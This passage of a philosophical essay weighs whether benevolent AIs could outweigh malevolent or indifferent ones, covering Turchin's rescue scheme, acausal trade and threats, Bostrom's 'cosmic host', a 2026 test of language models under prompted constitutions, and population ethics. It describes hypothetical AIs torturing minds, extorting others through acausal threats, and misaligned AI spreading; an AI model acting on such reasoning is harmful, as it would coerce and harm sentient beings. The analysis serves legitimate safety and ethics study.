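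A lead in resources may also not be enough for the benevolent side, because it has to protect everyone while the malevolent side can choose its victims. Suppose a million benevolent AIs face one malevolent AI with the same resources as each of them. If the benevolent AIs divide their efforts equally among a billion possible people, each person gets a thousandth of one AI's resources. If the malevolent AI spends everything on a single person, that person has a 99.9% chance of staying in torment. There are far more than a billion possible minds, so the protection for each would be even thinner.

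Turchin thinks malevolent AIs would struggle to target the same victim, because AIs that can't communicate can only agree on a victim by reasoning that benevolent AIs could also follow. But an AI that acts alone and picks its victim at random doesn't need an agreement, and Turchin concedes that it could succeed if it devoted a whole observable universe to that victim.

### Whether the victim is better off

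The rescue changes nothing in the place where the torture happens. The malevolent AI's computer runs the same program whether or not benevolent AIs exist:

| At the next moment | Without the rescue | With the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in agony | 1 | 1 |
| Versions in relief | 0 | 1,000 |
| Share in agony | 100% | 0.1% |

If the amount of suffering is what matters, the benevolent AI has created 1,000 pleasant lives but done nothing for the victim. The procedure dilutes suffering moments with happy ones, as Turchin says, but it doesn't remove any of the suffering.

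Someone who accepts his view of identity can reply that victims care about what will happen to them next, and that a 99.9% chance of relief is worth a great deal to them, just as patients look forward to an anaesthetic. But unlike an anaesthetic, the rescue always leaves one version of the victim in pain. After an hour of one-second steps, that version will have had good reason to expect relief 3,600 times and been disappointed every time.

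The rescue could also add suffering. For pain beyond the human range, Turchin wants the relief to be gradual, so that each rescued version is similar enough to the victim to count as the same person. If 1,000 versions each felt 1% of the original pain for one moment, their total pain would be ten times what the victim felt in the moment before.

Turchin recognizes that copying people who suffer might increase total suffering. He also warns that the benevolent AIs might lose, or might misunderstand happiness and fill the universe with something worthless. The rescue would take nearly all the matter they could reach, which could prevent alien civilizations from ever arising. The AIs could instead use that matter to create much happier people from scratch. He therefore advises against making any AI carry out the rescue until it is superintelligent and has proved to be benevolent, when it could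 judge for itself whether the plan is good.

In Turchin's other proposal, a benevolent AI would send a tiny self-copying robot back in time through a wormhole, and its copies would live secretly in people's brains and switch off unbearable pain. Nobody knows whether such a trip is possible, and Turchin thinks it would save the past of a similar world, not our own.

### Cooperation without contact

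Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on what it infers about the other's reasoning. It could prevent suffering directly by changing what other AIs do.

The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If you play against an exact copy of yourself in another room, the copy will almost certainly make the same choice as you. You can therefore expect either mutual cooperation or mutual betrayal, and cooperation is better. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, defends it by arguing that two deterministic reasoners who follow the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions.

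Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied superrationality to a universe large enough to contain many civilizations that reason as we do. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. He argues that to get the full benefit, all participants should maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. The idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (EA Forum).

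A small trade shows how this could reduce suffering. Suppose a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximizer live in different universes. The paperclip maximizer uses workers that suffer, and could switch to painless ones at a cost of 1 unit by its own standards. The switch would be worth 50 units to the benevolent AI, which cares about suffering everywhere. The benevolent AI, in turn, could make some paperclips from spare material at a cost of 1 unit, and these would be worth 10 units to the paperclip maximizer. In each cell, the benevolent AI's gain comes first:

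| | Paperclip maximizer keeps its workers | Paperclip maximizer switches |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AI makes no paperclips | 0, 0 | 50, −1 |
| Benevolent AI makes paperclips | −1, 10 | 49, 9 |

Both AIs do better if both cooperate, but neither can see what the other does. Let *d* be how much more likely one AI is to cooperate if the other does. The benevolent AI expects to gain from cooperating if 50*d* > 1, or *d* is above 2%. The paperclip maximizer expects to gain if 10*d* > 1, or *d* is above 10%.

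A large benevolent majority makes the trade easier. If 99 benevolent AIs would all make paperclips, and each one's decision is equally correlated with the paperclip maximizer's, the paperclip maximizer could receive up to 990 units. It would then gain from switching if *d* were above about 0.1%. So indifferent AIs might treat their workers better because benevolent AIs are numerous, even if no benevolent AI could ever reach them. Since suffering workers might account for most of the suffering in the universe, this could matter more than anything benevolent AIs do about deliberate torture.

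### Weak correlation and disputed decision theory

The trade depends on the size of *d*, which nobody knows. Gloor's argument is strongest for near-identical reasoners. A benevolent AI and a paperclip maximizer may come from different species and reason differently, and one of them may never consider distant trades. Each would also have to guess what the other values. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about the goals of distant civilizations, but an AI that guesses badly could use its resources on something nobody wants.

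Philosophers also disagree about whether the reasoning is valid. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Making paperclips has no effect on a universe you can't reach, so under the causal theory the benevolent AI loses 1 unit and gains nothing. If the paperclip maximizer is 50% confident in the evidential theory and averages the gains under both theories, a trade with one partner requires *d* to be above 20% instead of 10%. It's also unclear whether averaging across theories makes sense.

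The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of the research on these trades, and its *Overview* lists papers on the topic up to 2025. Several are about asymmetric cases or whether our choices resemble those of AIs. CLR does not currently prioritize research on the topic.

### An AI that only wants cruelty

Trade can't restrain an AI whose only goal is suffering, because a benevolent AI has nothing acceptable to offer it. Suppose the benevolent AI wants *V* to be as high as possible, where *V* measures how well everyone's life goes, and the malevolent AI wants it to be as low as possible. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the sum they would jointly maximize is

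*w*₁*V* − *w*₂*V* = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*V*.

No deal between benevolent and malevolent AIs can make both sides better off, however large the majority is. If the benevolent side has more weight, the best joint plan is for the malevolent AIs to stop torturing people and help them. The malevolent AIs would get nothing in return, so they have no reason to take part. If the malevolent side had more weight, the plan would require benevolent AIs to torture people.

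Some malevolent AIs would have other goals to bargain over. One that wanted both torture and monuments to its builder might give up some torture for more monuments elsewhere. A fanatic's AI might accept a milder punishment if benevolent AIs promoted other parts of its religion. So AIs that are cruel for mixed reasons would be the easiest to restrain, and an AI with a reversed sign would be the hardest.

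### Threats from a distance

The reasoning that supports trade between AIs in different universes might also support threats between them. A malevolent AI could decide to torture people in its own universe unless benevolent AIs elsewhere make what it wants. It can't send them this demand, so they would have to infer it. They would also have to believe that the malevolent AI could predict their answer and act on it.

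Turchin doubts that such threats work. He mentions Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. As far as he knows, nobody has ever given in to this threat. Humans may be a poor test of such threats, though, because we can't predict a superintelligence well enough to know what it would punish.

Threats are more dangerous when the AIs being threatened reason alike. Suppose the malevolent AI would lose 100 units by torturing its victims and gain 1 unit from each AI that gives in. It wouldn't threaten a single AI on those terms. But a million benevolent AIs might all care about the same victims, and if they reason alike, they will either all give in or all refuse. The threat is then worthwhile if the chance that they give in is above about 1 in 10,000. A large benevolent majority could therefore be a more tempting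 target than a small one.

The same correlation also protects benevolent AIs if they refuse to give in to threats. When one of them decides never to give in, it can expect the others to decide the same, and then only a spiteful AI would still have a reason to threaten them. Refusing also avoids having to choose between contradictory demands. For every possible AI that threatens torture unless others make paperclips, another might threaten torture unless they destroy paperclips.

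It is unclear whether threats would cancel the gains from trade. In the example, the benevolent AI gains 49 units from a successful trade. If its interest in distant AIs also exposed it to one threat that made it lose more than 49 units, it would have done better to ignore them. An AI that traded and reliably refused threats would keep the gains, but it would need to distinguish trades from threats. An offer to switch to painless workers in return for paperclips looks much like a threat to keep using workers that suffer. One test is whether the other AI would have caused the suffering anyway, but an AI in another universe can't easily check.

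### Norms for the whole cosmos

If enough superintelligences reasoned this way, their separate trades might turn into a shared set of rules. Alexander imagined the most complete version of this. According to *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary with the same title as his essay, he combined five ideas:

- Acausal trade.
- Value handshakes, in which AIs with different goals agree to pursue a mixture of them.
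- Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay someone who would have rewarded you if a coin had landed the other way.
- Simulation capture, in which an AI copies people so that they should expect to find themselves in its simulation.
- A multiverse in which every mathematically possible world exists.

The result is a single "superentity" that is identical to the moral law. According to the commentary, it is plausible that most superintelligences will follow one dominant law, but that law will likely look mostly alien to us. This is a serious objection to the hope that the law would protect victims. A mixture of all superintelligences' goals would also reflect the goals of indifferent AIs, and if those AIs held most of the resources, most of the law might be about things like paperclips.

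Bostrom more cautiously proposes a "cosmic host", the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could include galactic civilizations, the makers of simulations or a god. The host could influence the inhabitants of places it doesn't control by predicting how they will behave and, depending on the prediction, changing things they care about elsewhere.

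Bostrom suggests that the host's members might come to share norms because advanced societies tend to develop in the same direction, because members meet and negotiate, or because they model each other's choices. Even enemies might agree on some norms, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Other AIs would have a prudential reason to comply if the host's treatment of things they care about depends on whether they comply. They might also have a moral reason, much as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open.

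The norms might not forbid cruelty. Bostrom thinks they might let each member use part of its resources for its own purposes, which could include torture. He also suggests that the host may care more about whether a new AI cooperates than about what it wants. If so, a torturer that honoured its agreements might be more welcome than a benevolent AI that kept interfering with its neighbours.

His remarks about greed are more encouraging. He observes that people would much rather have a certainty of one galaxy than a 1% chance of 100, because most human goals don't need that many resources. An AI with similarly modest goals has little to gain from conflict. But a torturer with such goals could be satisfied with one galaxy of victims, which would still be an s-risk.

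### The 2026 tests

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 research project, first examined the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, then tested whether current language models would follow his norms. The argument assumes that distant civilizations are rational in a sense we would recognize, coordinate with each other, and hold stable preferences about the whole cosmos. It also assumes that some of those preferences give us reasons to comply, and that a superintelligence could discover them. Each assumption depends on the ones before it.

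The researcher doubts several of them. Octopuses solve problems without anything like human technology or morality, so alien minds might be effective without reasoning as we do. Some civilizations might hide, ignore everyone else or sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing takes less energy. And if one civilization is far stronger than the others, it would be imposing its rules, not sharing norms with them. The researcher proposes a short list of norms that cooperative civilizations might accept, including a priority on preventing extreme suffering. But the list applies only to agents that are already reflective and cooperative, so it leaves out the malevolent AIs that most need to be restrained.

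For the tests, language models played six delegates in a moral parliament: a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a member of the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and a delegate for the cosmic host. The delegates wrote constitutions for a superintelligence that gave the host varying amounts of weight. The researcher then put these constitutions in the prompts of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, and gave the models 30 moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, a model could put human welfare first, reduce suffering or follow the host's presumed norms.

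The constitutions affected the models very differently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms in 18% of cases without a constitution, 35% with one that expressed 90% confidence in the host, and about 3% with one that expressed 10% confidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rate by just 3 percentage points under the 90% constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less likely to follow the host. Another constitution left out aliens and simulations, and instructed models to choose policies as if they were choosing for all similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro followed the host even more often under this one, which suggests that mentioning aliens wasn't the only cause of the increase.

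In one dilemma, following the host meant accepting the intense suffering of trillions of simulated minds. Several models that sided with the host without a constitution switched to preventing the suffering when they had one, because the 90% constitution also prioritized preventing severe harm. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 wrote that if similar agents everywhere accepted torture as collateral damage, they would destroy the basis for cooperation. A benevolent majority would hope other AIs reach a conclusion close to this, but the model was already under a constitution that prioritized preventing suffering.

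Most results come from only three runs of the 30 dilemmas, so Opus 4.6's 3-point shift amounts to about three answers out of 90. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, and it is unclear whether the models that answered them were reasoning or matching familiar patterns. A constitution in a prompt may also have much less effect than one used in training. The 90% constitution raised support for the host by 17 points in Gemini 3 Pro and by 12 points in its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

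The differences between models still matter for distant cooperation. Human companies trained all of these models, largely on human writing, yet the models disagreed about whether to follow the host at all. AIs from different planets would have much less in common, so there is less reason to expect a high correlation between their decisions. Superintelligences might agree more than these models do if better reasoning leads to the same decision theory, but the tests can't show whether it does.

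## Whether more benevolent AIs would mean a better universe

Even if benevolent AIs greatly outnumbered malevolent ones, most victims of the malevolent AIs would probably remain in torment. The universe could still be good on balance if benevolent AIs created enough happiness elsewhere and if happiness in one place can make up for torture in another.

### A weighted sum

The simplest way to find the balance is to take each kind of AI and multiply the number of AIs by the resources each one has and by the value that each unit of resources produces. Suffering counts as negative value, and the total for the universe is the sum over all kinds. In the earlier population of 99 benevolent AIs, 1 malevolent and 900 indifferent, suppose each AI has one unit of resources. If each benevolent AI produces 1 unit of good, the malevolent one *m* units of harm and each indifferent one *s* units of harm,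 the total is

*W* = 99 − *m* − 900*s*.

If the indifferent AIs cause no suffering, the malevolent AI cancels all the good only if it does 99 times as much harm per unit of resources as a benevolent AI does good. If it does only as much harm as one benevolent AI does good, the indifferent AIs can cancel the remaining good by each causing suffering equal to about 11% of the good one benevolent AI does.

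| Harm by the malevolent AI (*m*) | Harm by each indifferent AI that brings the total to zero (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 0.054 |
| 99 | 0 |

Making the malevolent AI ten times as harmful barely changes how much suffering each indifferent AI must cause to bring the total to zero. A much larger benevolent lead over malevolent AIs doesn't change it much either. Suppose there are a million benevolent AIs, one malevolent AI and 9 million indifferent ones. This is the lead Turchin hopes for, but the total is still zero if each indifferent AI causes 0.11 units of suffering and the malevolent AI's harm is small by comparison. In this case, the ratio of benevolent to indifferent AIs matters far more than the ratio of benevolent to malevolent ones.

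The value per unit of resources depends on what share of its resources an AI spends on minds, how strongly those minds feel, and how much their suffering counts against other minds' happiness. Most of the disagreement about the balance is about these three quantities.

### Whether pleasure costs as much as pain

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) calls hardware optimized for pleasure "hedonium" and hardware optimized for pain "dolorium". The net pleasure in a colonized galaxy is roughly the expected amount of hedonium times its pleasure per joule, *H*, minus the expected amount of dolorium times its pain per joule, *D*.

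His default guess is that *H* = *D*. If pleasure and pain both require links to memory, reflection and decision-making, they should take the same amount of computing. Pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals, because a fatal injury reduces an animal's expected offspring far more than one act of sex increases them. But an engineer who wants as much pleasure as possible has no reason to copy this imbalance.

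Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's essay, objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pain is easier to induce than pleasure. Shulman replies that evolution linked pain to damage, and that designers of artificial minds need not keep that link. This is a good answer for minds that exist only to feel, but it is less convincing for minds that must also respond accurately to the world, because the world can go wrong in more ways than it can go right.

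Knutsson (2017) doubts that it means anything to ask whether hardware could produce pleasure as efficiently as pain until someone defines a unit of each. We can't say whether a joule of energy could produce more fear or more pride, for instance, because we have no units for either. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference that someone can notice. But hardware that produced as many noticeable differences as possible might not suffer severely. Knutsson adds that hardware that feels pain might be cheaper or easier to develop than hardware that feels pleasure, even if the two were equally efficient.

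If all 99 benevolent AIs made only hedonium and the malevolent one made only dolorium, the total would be positive even if *D* were 50 times *H*, as long as the indifferent AIs caused little suffering. A bigger question is whether benevolent AIs would want to make hedonium. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences, because they also value things like friendship and knowledge. DiGiovanni argues that if a good life needs many such ingredients together, it will be much harder to produce than a terrible life, which needs only pain. If a rich life contains a thousandth as much good per unit of energy as dolorium contains harm, *m* is 1,000 and the total is at best −901.

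Hedonium and dolorium may also tend to occur together. Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, pointed out that civilizations that care about pleasure are the ones that rivals could extort by threatening to create pain. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, AIs competing for territory will probably produce little of either. Shulman replied by asking whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

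### Suffering as a side effect

An indifferent AI might create suffering minds in simulations, as well as the suffering workers that Sotala and Gloor describe. To predict an alien civilization's behavior, for example, it could simulate the species' evolution many times, including billions of years of hunger and predation. If the simulated animals were conscious, their suffering would be real.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions the worry that people who treat animals badly may also mistreat digital minds, which they might see mainly as tools. Since software is easy to copy, one mistreated digital worker could become trillions.

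Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are less worried about such tools. They suggest that agents who don't care about their tools' welfare will affect it only through side effects, and they treat those effects as random in expectation. A commenter quoted in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* replies that indifference to chickens has led to severe confinement, disease, breeding that causes chronic pain, and birds being boiled alive.

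Chickens may be a misleading example, because farmers keep them in conditions very different from those in which their needs evolved. An AI that designed its workers from scratch could leave out any need that the work didn't require. But it might also find pain useful. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding notes that intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive. If AIs compete as fiercely as animals did, they might design workers to suffer as much as possible because that would motivate them best.

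The intensity of this suffering could determine whether pleasure outweighs suffering overall. Shulman expects computers optimized for other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. If workers produce a thousandth as much suffering per unit of energy as hedonium produces pleasure, the 900 indifferent AIs cause at most 0.9 units of harm, far less than the 99 units of pleasure from hedonium. But if the benevolent AIs create rich lives with a hundredth as much pleasure as hedonium, they produce only 0.99 units. The harm from the indifferent AIs could nearly cancel this, even before counting the malevolent one.

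### Very good and very bad futures

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill is cautiously optimistic about humanity's future. He thinks the worst possible future is more bad than the best is good, but that the best is much more likely because people seldom pursue harm for its own sake. This gives him some hope that the future's expected value is positive. If the worst future were ten times as bad as the best is good, the best would have to be more than ten times as likely for the expected value to be positive.

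One reader objected that this comparison ignores everything between the extremes. Where nobody steers events towards good or harm, evolution still produces conscious animals. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a moment but can rarely gain many that quickly, so evolution may give animals more pain than pleasure. The middle would also include indifferent AIs and the planets that no AI has reached.

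Humans could add to this suffering by spreading wildlife through space. DiGiovanni imagines a one-in-a-million chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with animals, or run simulations on that scale. In expectation, that would add about one Earth's worth of animals. But animals use so little energy that Shulman would expect even a terraformed planet full of them to be negligible compared with hedonium or dolorium. Animals could determine whether happiness outweighs suffering only if hedonium and dolorium are both uncommon.

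### Whether happiness can outweigh torture

So far, one unit of happiness has cancelled one unit of suffering. People who think suffering matters more can multiply it by a weight *k*:

*W* = 99 − *k*(*m* + 900*s*).

If the malevolent AI causes 1 unit of harm and the indifferent ones cause none, the total is positive as long as *k* is less than 99.

In surveys reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022), people on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they considered a population better than none. A weight of 3 would leave the example universe far above zero. But in a pilot study that asked about pushing a button to create a new world, the median answer was 100 happy people for each person who suffered, which would put the total at −1. One of the researchers later warned that small changes in wording greatly changed the answers,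 so neither number is very reliable.

Vinding doesn't think any finite weight on extreme suffering is high enough, because he thinks happiness can never make up for it. On his view, a universe with even one malevolent AI would be bad on balance, however many benevolent ones it had. He argues that torment is always a problem for the person who feels it, while a lack of happiness isn't a problem if nobody exists to miss it. Some victims would say that nothing could compensate for their pain, and anyone who calls the universe good on balance overrules them.

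Shulman suspects that people would give less extra weight to suffering if they had experienced pleasure as intense as hedonium's. Vinding replies that most of us haven't experienced the worst suffering either, so fuller experience might push us the other way. He also argues that equally intense pleasure and pain need not be equally important. His second point is stronger, because even if we could measure feelings perfectly, we still wouldn't know how to weigh one person's torture against another's joy.

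DiGiovanni supports views like Vinding's by pointing to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a problem for judging a world only by its total happiness minus its total suffering. By that measure, a world where everyone is blissful can be worse than one where huge numbers of people suffer constantly, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Few people find this easy to accept, and the victims of a malevolent AI could be in the same position as those who suffer in the second world.

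Refusing all such trades also has unwelcome results, since an infinitesimal chance of one life of extreme suffering might then outweigh a certainty of trillions of blissful lives. Vinding considers this partly a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. People also accept small risks of agony when they drive for fun, which suggests that they trade pleasure against extreme suffering in their own lives. This is weaker evidence about trades across the universe, because a driver accepts much of the risk for herself, while the victims of a malevolent AI would gain nothing from happy people in other galaxies.

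### Whether humanity's survival is good in expectation

Brauner and DiGiovanni disagree about whether reducing the risk of human extinction makes the future better in expectation, which is a smaller version of the same question. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that it does. They expect later generations to know more than we do and have more time to reflect, and so to tend toward values we would endorse if we thought longer. They also argue that even people who expect humanity to do more harm than good should consider who might replace it, since another species or an alien civilization could take over the same space.

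DiGiovanni turns this second argument into a test. Let *p* be the chance that someone else colonizes space if humans die out, and let *x* be how many times worse that would be than colonization by humans. For a person who thinks human colonization would be bad, survival is the lesser evil only if

*px* > 1.

If *p* is one half, the replacements have to be more than twice as bad as humans. In a universe crowded with expanding civilizations, *p* is close to 1 and they need only be slightly worse. DiGiovanni doesn't think the evidence shows that the replacements would be worse.

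The two sides also disagree about whether humans would relieve more suffering among aliens than they cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic goals as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni considers even 10 to 1 generous, partly because people who want life to spread may increase suffering while trying to help. He changes only this ratio in the estimate, which is enough to reverse its conclusion. Neither ratio comes from data, so the estimate shows how sensitive the answer is to this guess more than it shows which answer is right.

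Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that reducing the sources of extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction. Those sources could also cause catastrophes that people survive, and he expects such catastrophes to make the long-term future worse.

### How population ethics changes the answer

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Mogensen discusses what its theories imply about the value of continued human survival, and those theories can also be applied to the whole universe. Suppose each benevolent AI in the example supports a billion people with a welfare of +1, the malevolent AI supports a billion with a welfare of −10, and the indifferent AIs support nobody.

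| Theory | What counts | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of everyone's welfare | +89 billion |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | The amount by which each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level | Positive if the level is below 0.89 |
| Average utilitarianism | Average welfare | +0.89 |
| Negative utilitarianism | Only suffering | −10 billion |
| Procreation asymmetry | New miserable lives count against an outcome, but new happy lives don't count in its favour | −10 billion |
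| Conservatism | Keeping valuable things that already exist | Depends on what survives, not on how many new happy people there are |

The average view oddly ranks this universe below one that contains a single person with a welfare of +1, even though it has 99 billion people who are just as happy. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the result depends heavily on the critical level. The total is +39 billion if the level is 0.5 and −6 billion if it is 0.95.

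Adding more benevolent AIs makes the universe better under the first three theories, but not under negative utilitarianism or the asymmetry. Under those two, the number of victims matters, and the ratio of benevolent to malevolent AIs matters only where more benevolent AIs would mean fewer victims.

### The total and the difference we can make

A decision should be based on the difference between the available outcomes, and nobody has to choose between the whole universe and nothing. Mogensen compares possible worlds that have the same past but differ in whether humanity dies out, rather than asking whether all of history has been worth it.

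Suppose the total value of the universe is either 10^40 units or −10^40 units. An AI that prevents the torture of a billion people improves the universe by the same amount in both cases, as long as values simply add up. Even if both totals are infinite, the AI can compare the parts it affects. A superintelligence would therefore be making a mistake if it stopped preventing torture because the universe was already good on balance, or because it was bad.

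The total can still matter indirectly. Under average utilitarianism, creating a person whose welfare is 0.5 makes things worse if the average is 0.89 but better if it is 0.2, so the value of a new life depends on how well off people in other galaxies are. Other civilizations may also be evidence about our own. If civilizations like ours usually build AIs that cause more suffering than happiness, we should worry that humans will too.

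### What similar civilizations would mean for our priorities

Other civilizations can take the space that we don't, which also affects the value of our choices. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, Riché argues that this makes preventing human extinction much less valuable but leaves alignment as valuable as before. The argument applies to people who care equally about all minds and give great weight to the distant future.

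*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that if humanity never expanded into space, other civilizations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources we would have taken. Riché starts from this estimate and assumes that these civilizations would produce 90% as much value from each unit of resources as we would. They would then recover about 75% of the value of a human future (0.84 × 0.9), and extinction would lose only the other 25%.

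Suppose an expanding human civilization has an even chance of being aligned, and an aligned future is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. The expected value of human expansion is then 0.5. If humans die out, the expected value from other civilizations is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375.

| Change | Gain if nobody else would use the resources | Gain if others recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity expands instead of dying out | 0.5 | 0.125 |
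| An expanding civilization is aligned instead of misaligned | 1 | 1 |
| A misaligned AI never leaves Earth | 0 | 0.375 |

Alignment keeps its full value because a misaligned AI would occupy space that others could have used well. Preventing such an AI from expanding also becomes valuable, since better civilizations could then use that space. Riché suggests that some safety work could do harm if it helped a misaligned AI survive long enough to spread, though he considers this unlikely.

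Forethought reaches the related conclusion, without relying on aliens, that many other projects rival reducing existential risk, even for people who care most about the distant future. None of this makes extinction acceptable. Riché's calculation leaves out the deaths of everyone alive today, and DiGiovanni, who doubts that survival has positive expected value, firmly opposes any attempt to cause extinction.

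Much of the argument depends on the 84%. Friederich and Wenmackers' objections leave open the possibility that expanding civilizations are so rare that no other would reach our part of space. In that case, nobody would replace us and extinction would lose everything. The estimate also depends on decision theory. At a minimum, Riché assumes that when we make a choice, we should count the effects of our exact copies elsewhere making the same choice.

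The 90% figure is even less certain. Riché's best guess is 95–99%, but he gives an 80% chance that the ratio is between 0.25 and 2. At 0.25, others would recover only 21% of the value of a human future if we went extinct. At 2, they would produce 1.68 times as much value as we would, so our expansion would make the universe worse.

One critic, whose objection appears on a page of Riché's posts, asks why an alien future should have the same expected value as a human one. Suppose a human future is worth *V*, but people's choices could raise this to *V*+ or lower it to *V*−. It seems arbitrary to assign the alien future *V* rather than *V*+ or *V*−. Riché replies that this hardly matters if the values differ by less than 1%. He thinks the difference may be that small until people know much more about the effects of their actions.

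This reply conflicts with Riché's view of alignment. If our choices can't change the expected value of a human future by more than 1%, trying to improve that future gains very little. He can't use our ignorance to treat alien and human futures as equally good, then assume that we know enough to make a human future much better. He could answer that alignment is an unusually clear case, because we have better reasons to prefer an aligned AI to a misaligned one than to prefer humans to aliens. That seems right if aligned AIs would value all minds, but it is less obvious if they would serve only their makers.

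Our ignorance may be the strongest objection. Riché admits that we don't understand consciousness or know what we should try to maximize, and that small disturbances could overturn any prediction over billions of years. He responds by treating human and alien futures as about equally valuable in expectation. But not knowing which future is better is different from having reason to think they are equally good. Someone this uncertain could decline to give either future an expected value. Riché would then have no estimate of the value of preventing extinction to reduce by 75%, and no estimate of the value of alignment to compare it with.
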